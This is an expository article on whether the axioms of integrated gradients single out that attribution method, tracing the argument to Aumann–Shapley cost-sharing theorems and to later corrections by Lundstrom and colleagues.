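# Whether the axioms of integrated gradients determine it uniquely

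## Attribution, integrated gradients and its axioms

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a neural network's output for a particular input. It assigns each feature of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, a numerical share of that output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. When an explanation looked wrong in a test, they could not tell whether the fault lay with the explanation method, the network, or the unnatural images the test produced. So they wrote a short list of axioms, properties that any such method ought to have, and argued that the list leads to IG. Mathematicians later found other methods that satisfy the same axioms, and then proved that IG is the only method satisfying certain other lists.

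### What an attribution answers

Suppose a network takes a photograph with features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a score F(x) for "dog". An attribution is a list of n numbers, one per feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to the score. A doctor might use one to see which part of a retinal scan led a network to diagnose eye disease. A developer might use one to find out that a network relies on something irrelevant. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues found a question-answering model that treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

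To say that a pixel contributed to a network's score is to compare that score with what it would have been without the pixel. But a pixel always has some value, so someone has to choose a reference input x′, the baseline, to represent absence. The usual baseline is a black image for photographs and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents the word. The attribution then divides up the difference F(x) − F(x′). If the score at the baseline is close to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, this difference is nearly equal to the score F(x).

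Integrated gradients (IG) attributes the change in a model's output between a baseline and an input, so different baselines can give different but valid attributions for the same model and input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), because only the second feature has changed.

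### From the gradient to the integral

The partial derivative ∂ᵢF is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives. A natural first attempt at attribution is to multiply each feature's value by its partial derivative at the input. This works well for a linear model but can fail badly for a neural network. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output has risen by 1, but the derivative at the input is zero, so the only feature gets no credit.

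IG repairs this by collecting derivatives all the way from the baseline to the input, along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ(x, x′, F) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The attribution to feature i is the average derivative with respect to that feature along the line, multiplied by the change in the feature. In the example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, which equals the full rise in the function's value.

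Nothing so far forces the line to be straight. Let γ(t) be any reasonably smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The path method for γ is

Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt) dt

and IG is the case γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′), where dγᵢ/dt is simply xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Only the route matters. Travelling it faster or slower leaves the integral unchanged.

In practice a computer replaces the integral by a sum over m evenly spaced points:

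IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂ᵢF(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, needed more for some baselines. Its final calculation used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) applies a standard bound to path attributions, by which the error in the total is at most L·d²/(2m). Here d is the length of the line, L is an upper limit on how quickly the gradient can change along it, and m is the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps halves the bound.

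The usual check is to add up the approximate attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) contains a short proof that the difference equals the numerical error of the summed integral. The check can miss errors in single features because they can cancel. For F = x₁² − x₂² from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a one-step sum gives (2, −2). The correct attributions are (1, −1), and both pairs add up to zero.

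### Monotone paths and ensembles

A path is monotone if no feature's value reverses direction along it. A monotone path stays inside the box that has the baseline and the input at opposite corners, so a feature with the same value at both ends cannot change and gets zero attribution. A path that leaves the box can give such a feature nonzero attribution. The 2017 paper mentions monotone paths and draws only monotone ones, but its formal definition omits the condition, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out. Much of the later argument depends on this omission.

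One can also average over paths. An ensemble of path methods is a weighted average of path attributions,

A(x, x′, F) = ∫ A^γ(x, x′, F) dμ(γ)

where A^γ is the attribution along the path γ and μ is a probability distribution over paths. The weights may depend on the input and the baseline but not on the model F. The best-known ensemble is the Shapley–Shubik method. It switches the features from baseline value to input value one at a time, does this for every possible order, and averages the results. With n features there are n! orders, each of which is a path along the edges of the box.

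### The six axioms

In what follows A(x, x′, F) is the attribution that some method gives, and Aᵢ is its entry for feature i.

*Completeness* means that the attributions sum to the change in output, A₁ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − F(x′). IG satisfies this by the chain rule. As t increases, F(γ(t)) changes at the rate Σᵢ ∂ᵢF(γ(t)) · dγᵢ/dt. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output, and integrating it term by term gives the sum of the attributions. Every path method satisfies completeness for the same reason.

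The 2017 paper states completeness for functions that are continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but these conditions are too weak. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, cite Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness for Lipschitz functions (those whose steepness has a fixed limit) that are differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. Common networks are Lipschitz, but they can fail the second condition. For F = max(x₁, x₂) and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the partial derivatives exist nowhere on the line, so IG is undefined.

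*Sensitivity(a)* requires that if x and x′ differ only in feature i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ ≠ 0. IG satisfies this axiom. Every other feature j gets zero attribution because xⱼ − x′ⱼ = 0, so by completeness feature i receives all of F(x) − F(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies Sensitivity(a). Lundstrom and colleagues corrected this, noting that the implication holds for IG and other monotone path methods, but not in general. A counterexample is F = x₁(1 − x₂) with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 0), and a path that runs in straight segments through (0, 1) and then (1, 1). The output stays at zero until the last segment, where only x₂ changes, so the attribution is (0, 1). This attribution is complete, but it gives all the credit to x₂ even though only x₁ differs between the baseline and the input.

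*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks have identical attributions if they give the same output for every input. IG satisfies this axiom because it uses only the function's gradient, which does not depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it. Both methods pass scores backwards through a network's layers using finite differences instead of derivatives, and the chain rule does not hold for finite differences. The paper compares ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) with ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which are equal everywhere. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, while each of the earlier methods gives them different attributions.

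*Linearity* requires that A(x, x′, αF + βG) = αA(x, x′, F) + βA(x, x′, G) for any numbers α and β. If a bank averages two credit models, each input's attribution should be the average of its attributions under the two models. IG satisfies this because differentiation and integration are linear.

*Dummy*, called Sensitivity(b) in the 2017 paper, requires Aᵢ = 0 if F does not depend on feature i. IG satisfies this axiom because ∂ᵢF is then 0 everywhere, so its integral is also 0.

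*Symmetry preservation* requires that if swapping the values of features i and j never changes F, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ whenever xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ. Integrated gradients satisfies this because coordinates i and j stay equal along the straight line from x′ to x, so their partial derivatives are equal by symmetry, and both features change by the same amount. The axiom puts no constraint on two features whose values differ at the input or at the baseline, even if they are interchangeable in F.

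### Where the path matters

The function F = x₁x₂ shows how much attributions can depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Its partial derivatives are ∂₁F = x₂ and ∂₂F = x₁. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), so the attributions sum to 1. On the straight line x₁ = x₂ = t, each feature gets ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2. If x₁ moves first, x₂ = 0 along that segment, so x₁ gets 0. Then x₂ rises with x₁ = 1 and gets 1, so the attribution is (0, 1). Moving x₂ first gives (1, 0) by the same argument.

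| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Curve x₂ = x₁² | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Lerma and Lucas show geometrically that, for this function, feature 1 gets the area under the path and feature 2 gets the area above it. Completeness holds because the two areas fill the square. Of the four paths in the table, only the straight line treats the two interchangeable features alike.

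The picture of areas generalises to any smooth F of two features. Suppose both features rise from baseline to input, plot x₂ vertically, and let one monotone path run above another. At a given value of x₁ the upper path is at some height u and the lower one at some height l. Feature 1 collects ∂₁F times each small step in x₁, so at this point the two paths differ by ∂₁F(x₁, u) − ∂₁F(x₁, l). That difference is the integral of ∂₂∂₁F from l up to u. Adding up over all values of x₁ gives

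A₁(upper path) − A₁(lower path) = ∬ ∂₁∂₂F dx₁ dx₂

with the double integral taken over the region between the paths. This is a case of Green's theorem, which converts an integral around a closed curve into an integral over the area inside it. By completeness, feature 2 loses exactly what feature 1 gains. Where the paths cross, the regions on either side of the crossing count with opposite signs. For x₁x₂ the mixed derivative ∂₁∂₂F is 1 everywhere, and the formula reduces to plain area. The two routes along the edges enclose the whole square, and the credit they give to feature 1 differs by 1.

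The mixed derivative measures interaction, that is, how much the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. If it is zero everywhere, F has the form g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), and the choice of path doesn't matter because every path attributes the same amount to feature i, gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ).

Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, made a related argument with Stokes's theorem, which extends Green's theorem to three dimensions. They also showed that the straight line and the Shapley–Shubik average agree, for any number of features, when a model consists of single-feature terms and products of two features. In two dimensions, they agree because the diagonal cuts the box into equal halves, so the two edge routes differ from it by the same amount in opposite directions. They can disagree when the mixed derivative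 varies. For F = x₁x₂² on the same square, IG gives (1/3, 2/3), while the average of the two edge routes is still (1/2, 1/2).

The same principle holds with many features. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) show in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that as one path is gradually deformed into another with the same endpoints, the attribution to feature i changes only through the mixed derivatives ∂ᵢ∂ⱼF with j ≠ i. These changes sum to zero over all the features, so changing the path redistributes credit without changing the total.

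The path can also affect attributions in ReLU networks, which are not smooth. When a network is built only from linear layers and ReLUs, its output consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and every mixed derivative is zero inside each piece. The function min(x₁, x₂) has this shape, yet the two edge routes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) give attributions of (0, 1) and (1, 0), just as they do for the product. All the interaction occurs on the crease x₁ = x₂, where the area formula for smooth functions does not apply.

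### What "uniquely determined" means

A list of axioms determines IG uniquely if IG satisfies every axiom on the list and no other method satisfies them all. The arguments above establish the first condition, apart from details about differentiability. Whether the second holds depends on what counts as a method and which functions it must handle.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) considers the broadest sensible class of methods, which includes any rule that turns an input, a baseline and a model into n numbers, even if the rule is undefined for some combinations. Path methods are a small subclass, so the claim that IG is the only path method satisfying the axioms is much weaker than the claim that it is the only method. The Shapley–Shubik average satisfies all six axioms but disagrees with IG on x₁x₂². Because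 it is an ensemble of paths rather than a single path, it disproves only the stronger claim, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this exception. The user supplies the baseline, so even a perfect uniqueness theorem would not show which baseline to choose.

Uniqueness depends just as much on the class of functions. It is easy to prove for additive models, which have no interactions, as Ward and colleagues do. They split the model into its one-feature terms. By the dummy axiom, each term contributes nothing to the attributions of the other features, and by completeness, its own feature gets the whole change in that term. Linearity lets them add the terms back together, so every method that satisfies the axioms gives the same attributions, whether it uses a straight path, some other path or no path at all. The proof no longer works once the class includes products such as x₁x₂, and the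 table above shows several path methods giving different attributions.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider analytic functions, which a power series describes near every point, and networks built from analytic layers and ReLUs, which include most networks used in practice. A uniqueness theorem for a narrower class does not automatically extend to either of these classes, because another method might agree with IG on the narrower class and differ outside it. This is a concern for the 2017 argument, which took its key theorem from economic research on cost sharing. The cost functions in that research never fall when demand rises, but a network's score can fall when an input rises.

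## Cost-sharing theorems behind the argument, 1974 to 2004

In a cost-sharing problem, several agents use a common service and must divide its cost. University departments, for example, may share a telephone system and receive a single bill. Agent i demands a quantity xᵢ ≥ 0, the function F(x₁, …, xₙ) gives the cost of meeting all the demands, and a rule turns F and x into n shares that add up to F(x). Choosing a rule is hard because the cost of serving one agent can depend on what the others demand. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, traces the axiomatic study of this problem to work that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

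Cost sharing corresponds to attribution if agents are treated as features, demands as feature values and cost as the model output. The cost shares are then attributions with a baseline of zero. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows how the main rules differ using the cost function F = (x₁ + x₂)³. A large user demands 5 units and a small user demands 1, so the total cost is 6³ = 216. Serving the large user alone would cost 125, and the small user alone 1. The other 90 arises only because they share the service, and each rule divides it differently between them.

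### Two ways to average marginal costs

The Shapley–Shubik method treats the agents as arriving one at a time, each with its whole demand. Each pays the amount it adds to the total cost. If the large user comes first, it pays 125 and the small user pays 91. If the small user comes first, it pays 1 and the large user pays 215. Averaging over the two orders gives shares of 170 for the large user and 46 for the small user.

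For n agents, the average over all n! orders is

Aᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (F(x_{S∪i}) − F(x_S))

where S runs over the groups that exclude agent i, and x_S is the list of demands with everyone outside S set to zero. The fraction in brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Ten agents can arrive in 3,628,800 orders but form only 1,024 groups, so the formula needs 1,024 cost calculations. For an image with thousands of pixels, even the number of groups is hopelessly large.

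If costs never fall as demand rises, no Shapley–Shubik share can be negative. Sundararajan and Najmi mistakenly give shares of 2.5 and −1.5 for F = min(x₁, x₂) with the same demands of 5 and 1. The correct shares are 1/2 each, because whichever demand is added second raises the minimum from 0 to 1.

The Aumann–Shapley method comes from *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley about games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. Billera, Heath and Raanan turned this theory into a way of setting prices, as *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices* (2004) recounts. In the telephone example, the players are the tiny units of calling time, rather than the departments. The price of one unit of agent i's demand is

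pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(tx) dt

and agent i pays xᵢpᵢ. This is the formula for IG with a baseline of zero.

*The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) gives the integral an economic interpretation. Suppose a producer makes the goods gradually, always in their final proportions, and charges for each small batch at the marginal cost at that moment. The price of each good is the average of these marginal costs. In the example, the marginal cost when a fraction t of the demand has been met is 3(6t)² = 108t² for both users. Its average is 36, so the large user pays 180 and the small user pays 36. According to Samet and Tauman, Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone bills.

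Sundararajan and Najmi point out that cutting each agent's demand into m equal parts and treating each part as a separate arrival moves the Shapley–Shubik shares towards the Aumann–Shapley shares as m grows. This happens because, in a random order of many small parts, the parts that have already arrived are usually close to a scaled-down copy of the whole demand, so the route stays close to the diagonal. In the example, the large user's share is exactly 180 − 10/m, which gives 170 with undivided demands, 175 with two parts each and 179 with ten.

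### Axioms that single out Aumann–Shapley

In 1982 Billera and Heath, and independently Mirman and Tauman, proved that Aumann–Shapley is the only pricing rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. Samet and Tauman gave another proof in the same year, using five:

- *Rescaling*: prices do not depend on units, so the price per tonne is 1,000 times the price per kilogram.
- *Consistency*: goods that play the same role in the cost function have the same price. If red and blue cars cost the same to make and only the total number of cars matters, both colours have the price of a car.
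- *Additivity*: if the cost is the sum of a labour cost and a materials cost, each price is the sum of the prices for labour and materials.
- *Positivity*: if more production never lowers the cost, no price is negative.
- *Cost sharing*: revenue equals cost, which is completeness under another name.

Consistency is the distinctive axiom. When units are interchangeable, consistency and cost sharing together require each unit to carry the average cost, so each agent pays in proportion to its demand. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe Billera and Heath's characterisation as based on this proportionality, and Mirman and Tauman's as similar.

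It may seem surprising that such axioms could force an integral along a straight line, since none of them mentions a path. The cost F = x₁x₂ shows how they do it. Start from the identity

½(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁x₂ + ½x₁² + ½x₂²

The cost on the left, ½(x₁ + x₂)², depends only on the total demand, so each unit of good 1 is priced at the average cost, ½(x₁ + x₂). By additivity, this price must equal the sum of good 1's prices under the three costs on the right. The cost ½x₁² involves only good 1 and contributes ½x₁. The cost ½x₂² does not involve good 1 and contributes nothing. Good 1's price under the remaining cost, x₁x₂, is therefore ½x₂, so agent 1 pays ½x₁x₂, half of that cost. At demands of (1, 1), agent 1 pays 1/2, the same value IG gives.

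The full proof extends the same method to all continuously differentiable cost functions. Any polynomial is a combination of powers of weighted sums, such as (2x₁ + 3x₂)³, and the rescaling axiom accounts for the weights. Polynomials can approximate any continuously differentiable cost function along with its marginal costs. By additivity and positivity, a small change in marginal costs changes prices only slightly, so the prices for polynomials determine the prices for all the other functions.

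Samet and Tauman also worked out what happens without the requirement that revenue equal cost. The other four axioms then allow exactly the rules

pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(tx) dμ(t)

where μ assigns non-negative weights to the points on the line from zero to x. Putting a weight of 1 on the endpoint t = 1 gives marginal cost pricing. Its counterpart for networks is to multiply each feature's value by its derivative at the input, the naive attribution that gives no credit once a function has gone flat. Completeness rules it out by forcing μ to be uniform. To see why, take a single good with cost xᵏ and demand 1. The price must be 1, so k∫tᵏ⁻¹ dμ(t) = 1 for every whole number k ≥ 1, and only the uniform weighting satisfies all these equations.

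Young (1985) started from a different condition, *symmetric monotonicity*. If one good's marginal cost is at least as high as another's at every level of production, its price must be at least as high too. The same holds when the marginal costs come from two different cost functions. For example, a department's unit charge should not rise when it makes its service cheaper to supply. Aumann–Shapley prices satisfy this condition because they average marginal costs over the same fractions of total demand. Shapley–Shubik prices violate it in the cubic example, where the two marginal costs are always equal and the prices should therefore be equal, but the large user pays 170/5 = 34 per unit and the small user pays 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later adapted Young's idea to networks.

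### Desirable properties that conflict

Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, compared rules that satisfy the additivity and dummy axioms. They considered four further axioms, two of which later became part of the argument for integrated gradients.

*Scale invariance* is the rescaling axiom stated for shares: changing the units in which an agent measures its demand leaves all the shares unchanged. Attribution also has to allow for a shifted zero point, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the resulting axiom is *affine scale invariance*. Let T replace feature i by cxᵢ + d, with c ≠ 0, and leave the other features alone. The axiom requires

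A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹)

where F∘T⁻¹ is the model that first converts the new units back into the old ones and then applies F. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that the 2017 paper on IG wrote T here in place of its inverse. IG satisfies the correct version because the change in the feature is multiplied by c while the derivative is divided by c.

*Proportionality*, which Friedman and Moulin call average cost pricing for homogeneous goods, requires cost shares to be proportional to demands when the cost depends only on the sum of the demands. For attributions, the corresponding axiom applies when the baseline is zero and the model's output depends only on the sum of its features.

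*Demand monotonicity* means that an agent who asks for more never pays less. The remaining axiom caps each agent's share when the goods are interchangeable.

Friedman and Moulin proved that scale invariance and proportionality leave only the Aumann–Shapley method. The methods that satisfy scale invariance and demand monotonicity are weighted averages over orders of arrival, and adding symmetry leaves only Shapley–Shubik. Demand monotonicity and the upper limit give serial cost sharing, in which all demands grow from zero at the same speed and each stops when it is met. In the cubic example, the two users split the cost of the first two units, which is 8, and the large user pays the other 208.

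| Rule | Shares in the cubic example | Scale invariance | Proportionality | Demand monotonicity | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | 180, 36 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shapley–Shubik | 170, 46 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Serial | 212, 4 | no | no | yes | yes |

No other combination of the four axioms is compatible with additivity and dummy, so no rule that satisfies those two has every desirable property. For example, if the small user starts counting in half units, its demand becomes 2 and the cost function becomes (x₁ + x₂/2)³. Its serial share then rises from 4 to 9, even though the actual quantities and the total cost are the same.

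Aumann–Shapley fails demand monotonicity for the cost F = x₁x₂²/(x₁ + x₂), with F = 0 at zero demand. When both agents demand 1 unit, the cost is 1/2 and agent 1 pays 1/8. If agent 1 triples its demand, the cost rises to 3/4 but its share falls to 3/32. The larger demand changes the proportions in which production grows, and agent 1's marginal cost is much lower at the new proportions. Shapley–Shubik raises agent 1's share from 1/4 to 3/8 for the same change. Someone who cares most about demand monotonicity therefore has an equally good theorem for choosing a different rule.

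### Friedman's path theorem

All three rules in the table are path methods or averages of them. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gave a direct proof that this is no coincidence. His theorem covers cost functions that are continuously differentiable, equal zero at zero demand and never fall when any demand rises. The baseline is zero, and the rule may never assign a negative share. Under these conditions, the following are equivalent:

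1. The rule satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy.
2. The rule is an ensemble of monotone path methods.

As in any ensemble, the weights on the paths may change with the demands x but not with the cost function F.

Proving that path methods and their averages satisfy the axioms is easier than proving the converse. Each path method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy, and averaging preserves all three. The cost shares are also nonnegative, because no demand falls along a monotone path from zero and marginal costs are never negative.

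The converse is harder. A version with whole units shows where the paths come from. Suppose two agents demand one unit each. The cost function then consists of three numbers: F(1,0), F(0,1) and F(1,1). By linearity, agent 1's share is a weighted sum of them,

A₁ = a·F(1,0) + b·F(0,1) + c·F(1,1)

If agent 1's demand has no effect on cost, then F(1,0) = 0 and F(1,1) = F(0,1). Agent 1 must pay nothing, so b = −c. If agent 2's demand has no effect, agent 1 must pay the whole cost F(1,0) = F(1,1), so a = 1 − c. Substituting gives

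A₁ = (1 − c)·F(1,0) + c·[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

Agent 1 pays F(1,0) if it arrives first and F(1,1) − F(0,1) if it arrives second. If the cost is 1 when both agents want the service and 0 otherwise, agent 1's share is c and agent 2's is 1 − c. Neither share may be negative, so c lies between 0 and 1. The rule is therefore a weighted average over the two orders, with weight c on agent 2 arriving first.

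Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, treat whole-number demands in general. They generalise an earlier theorem by Wang by dropping the dummy axiom, and find that the basic rules still allocate costs step by step along a chain of demands that does not depend on the cost function.

Friedman's theorem still allows every monotone path and every average of such paths, so further axioms are needed to single out one method. In an earlier working paper, Friedman showed that such axioms can work by restricting the paths. Scale-invariant paths generate the scale-invariant rules, and the same holds for demand monotonicity. Sundararajan and colleagues took a similar approach for networks in 2017, using Friedman's theorem to arrive at path methods and symmetry to select the straight line.

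### Why the assumptions suit costs

The zero baseline suits cost sharing because a bill reflects how much the agents' demands cost compared with no demand at all. Setting F(0) = 0 means that agents owe nothing when nobody demands anything. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that this assumption only simplifies the statement of completeness, which would otherwise need to subtract F(0).

The assumption that costs never fall as demand grows is also natural if disposal is free. If six units cost less to produce than five, a producer with an order for five could make six and throw one away, so the lowest cost of filling an order for five cannot exceed the lowest cost of filling an order for six.

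Continuous differentiability requires marginal costs to exist everywhere and to change without jumps, so the integral along any path is well defined. It is the least realistic assumption, even in economics. For example, a factory that fills one machine before starting a more expensive one has a kink in its cost function. *Cost sharing*, a study of the nondifferentiable case, notes that costs are piecewise linear in many applications. It extends the Aumann–Shapley rule to convex and piecewise linear costs. It also proves that the five axioms still determine the rule for piecewise linear costs and for convex costs whose marginal costs do not fall as production scales up.

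Non-negative shares follow the same reasoning as non-decreasing costs, since an agent whose demand can only add to the bill should not be paid to consume. Lundstrom and colleagues note that Friedman needs only additivity, A(x, F + G) = A(x, F) + A(x, G), instead of full linearity. Additivity gives A(x, 2F) = 2A(x, F), and by the same reasoning it covers every positive fraction. Non-negativity extends this to irrational multiples. If r < s, then (s − r)F is itself a cost function with non-negative shares, so the shares for rF cannot exceed those for sF. The shares for an irrational multiple must therefore lie between those for fractions just below and just above it.

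Non-negativity also ensures that a combination of paths is an average. In the two-agent example, setting c = 2 still satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy. If the service costs 1 when both agents want it and 0 otherwise, the shares are 2 and −1, which no average over the two orders can produce. A cost-sharing rule must not assign a negative share here, but an attribution method may, and the 2017 argument did not account for this difference.

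## The uniqueness claims of 2017 and 2020

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms after looking for an experiment that could distinguish good attribution methods from bad ones. In one candidate, a test from 2015, the experimenter randomly changes the brightness of the k pixels with the largest attributions and measures how far the network's score falls. A large fall suggests that the method found the pixels that mattered. But the altered photograph is unlike the images the network was trained on, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

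Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object in a photograph. This test is misleading whenever the network also uses the background. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as the insect, and a leaf may well be evidence for a butterfly.

So a bad result could come from unnatural data, a network that relies on the wrong things, or a faulty attribution method, and they could not think of a test that distinguished the three. They hoped that axioms would rule out a faulty method, so that they could learn something about the network from a strange attribution.

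They describe one case where this worked. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, IG gave identical attributions to several atoms that had different neighbours. They traced this odd result to the network's architecture, which never fully combined the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. As a result, two atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each kind, always contributed the same amount.

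### Why most earlier methods fail

The paper calls two of its axioms fundamental, Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance, and uses them to eliminate rivals.

Plain gradients fail Sensitivity(a) when a function has flattened out at the input, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has at x = 2. Sundararajan and colleagues saw the same failure in practice when gradients highlighted irrelevant parts of an image that the network had labelled "fireboat".

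Deconvolutional networks and guided back-propagation, two methods that send a signal backwards from the output to the pixels, fail the same axiom for a different reason. Both discard negative signals when they reach a ReLU. Take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

and hold x₁ at 3. As x₂ rises from 0 to 2, the output falls from 2 to 0. The signal that arrives at ReLU(x₂) is always negative, so both methods throw it away and give x₂ zero attribution at every input.

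DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid this problem by comparing the input with a baseline. At each unit, DeepLIFT replaces the derivative with a ratio: the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Because it compares two points some distance apart, it can see past a flat region. But DeepLIFT and LRP both fail implementation invariance. DeepLIFT's attributions for f and an equivalent network show how this happens:

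g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (3, 1). In f, the quantity inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to inner change is 1/2. ReLU(x₁) rises by 3 and ReLU(x₂), which is subtracted, rises by 1, so the attributions are (3/2, −1/2). In g, the inner quantity and the output both go from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. But ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by only 2, so the attributions are (2, −1). Both pairs add up to 1. The functions f and g agree at every input and differ only in whether the 1 is subtracted before or after x₁ passes through its ReLU.

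This matters outside toy examples because a large network usually has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs can end with different weights that compute the same function. A user would not want the explanation to depend on which run produced the network.

LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input, satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the network's outputs. But it is not guaranteed to satisfy Sensitivity(a), since the whole neighbourhood it samples may lie on a flat part of the function.

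IG satisfies both axioms, but so do many other methods, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that IG "certainly isn't the unique method" to do so. For example, moving x₁ to its final value first and then x₂ gives a method that depends only on the function and assigns a nonzero attribution to a feature if changing it alone changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore needed more axioms to single out IG.

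### Two steps to a unique method

The argument for uniqueness has two steps. Proposition 2 states that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Theorem 1 states that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues do not prove Proposition 2. They cite Friedman's 2004 theorem and briefly explain that they think it carries over because a cost-sharing problem is an attribution problem whose baseline is zero. Implementation invariance is missing from Friedman's list of axioms because economists work with the cost function itself, which has no layers or weights for a rule to depend on.

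Proposition 2 is looser than Friedman's theorem, on which it is based. The theorem concerns averages of monotone path methods, costs that never fall as demand rises, and rules that never assign a negative share. Proposition 2 omits these details, so Lundstrom and colleagues had to interpret it before they could test it. They reasoned that "path methods" must include ensembles, because if some path methods satisfy the four axioms then so do their averages, and that the paths must be monotone, because Friedman considered no others. They found a counterexample in 2022 even under this reading.

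The argument also has a gap between its two steps. Friedman's theorem would give ensembles of paths, while Theorem 1 selects IG only from among single-path methods. The axioms do not require a method to use a single path.

### The proof of Theorem 1

Symmetry preservation seems like a mild requirement. In a logistic model, Sigmoid(x₁ + x₂ + …), with every feature moving from 0 to 1, there is no obvious reason to give x₁ more credit than x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues prove in an appendix that, among path methods, only the one that uses the straight line preserves symmetry. Their one-paragraph proof is by contradiction. They take a path γ from the baseline (0, …, 0) to the input (1, …, 1) that is not straight, and look for a function on which integrating along γ gives two interchangeable features different credit.

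1. On the straight line between these points, all coordinates are equal at every moment. Since γ is not that line, two coordinates differ at some time t₀. Call the larger one i and the smaller one j, so that γᵢ(t₀) > γⱼ(t₀).

2. Let (t₁, t₂) be the longest interval around t₀ on which γᵢ stays above γⱼ. Both coordinates start at 0 and end at 1, so they must meet at each end of the interval. Let a be their common value at t₁ and b their common value at t₂.

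3. Define a function f that is 0 if min(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ a, is (b − a)² if max(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ b, and is (xᵢ − a)(xⱼ − a) otherwise. Swapping xᵢ and xⱼ does not change f, so a symmetry-preserving method must give the two features equal attributions.

4. Outside the interval f is constant along the path, so neither feature collects anything. Inside it, ∂ᵢf = γⱼ − a and ∂ⱼf = γᵢ − a, and ∂ⱼf is always the larger. Integrating, feature j ends up with more than feature i, which contradicts symmetry preservation.

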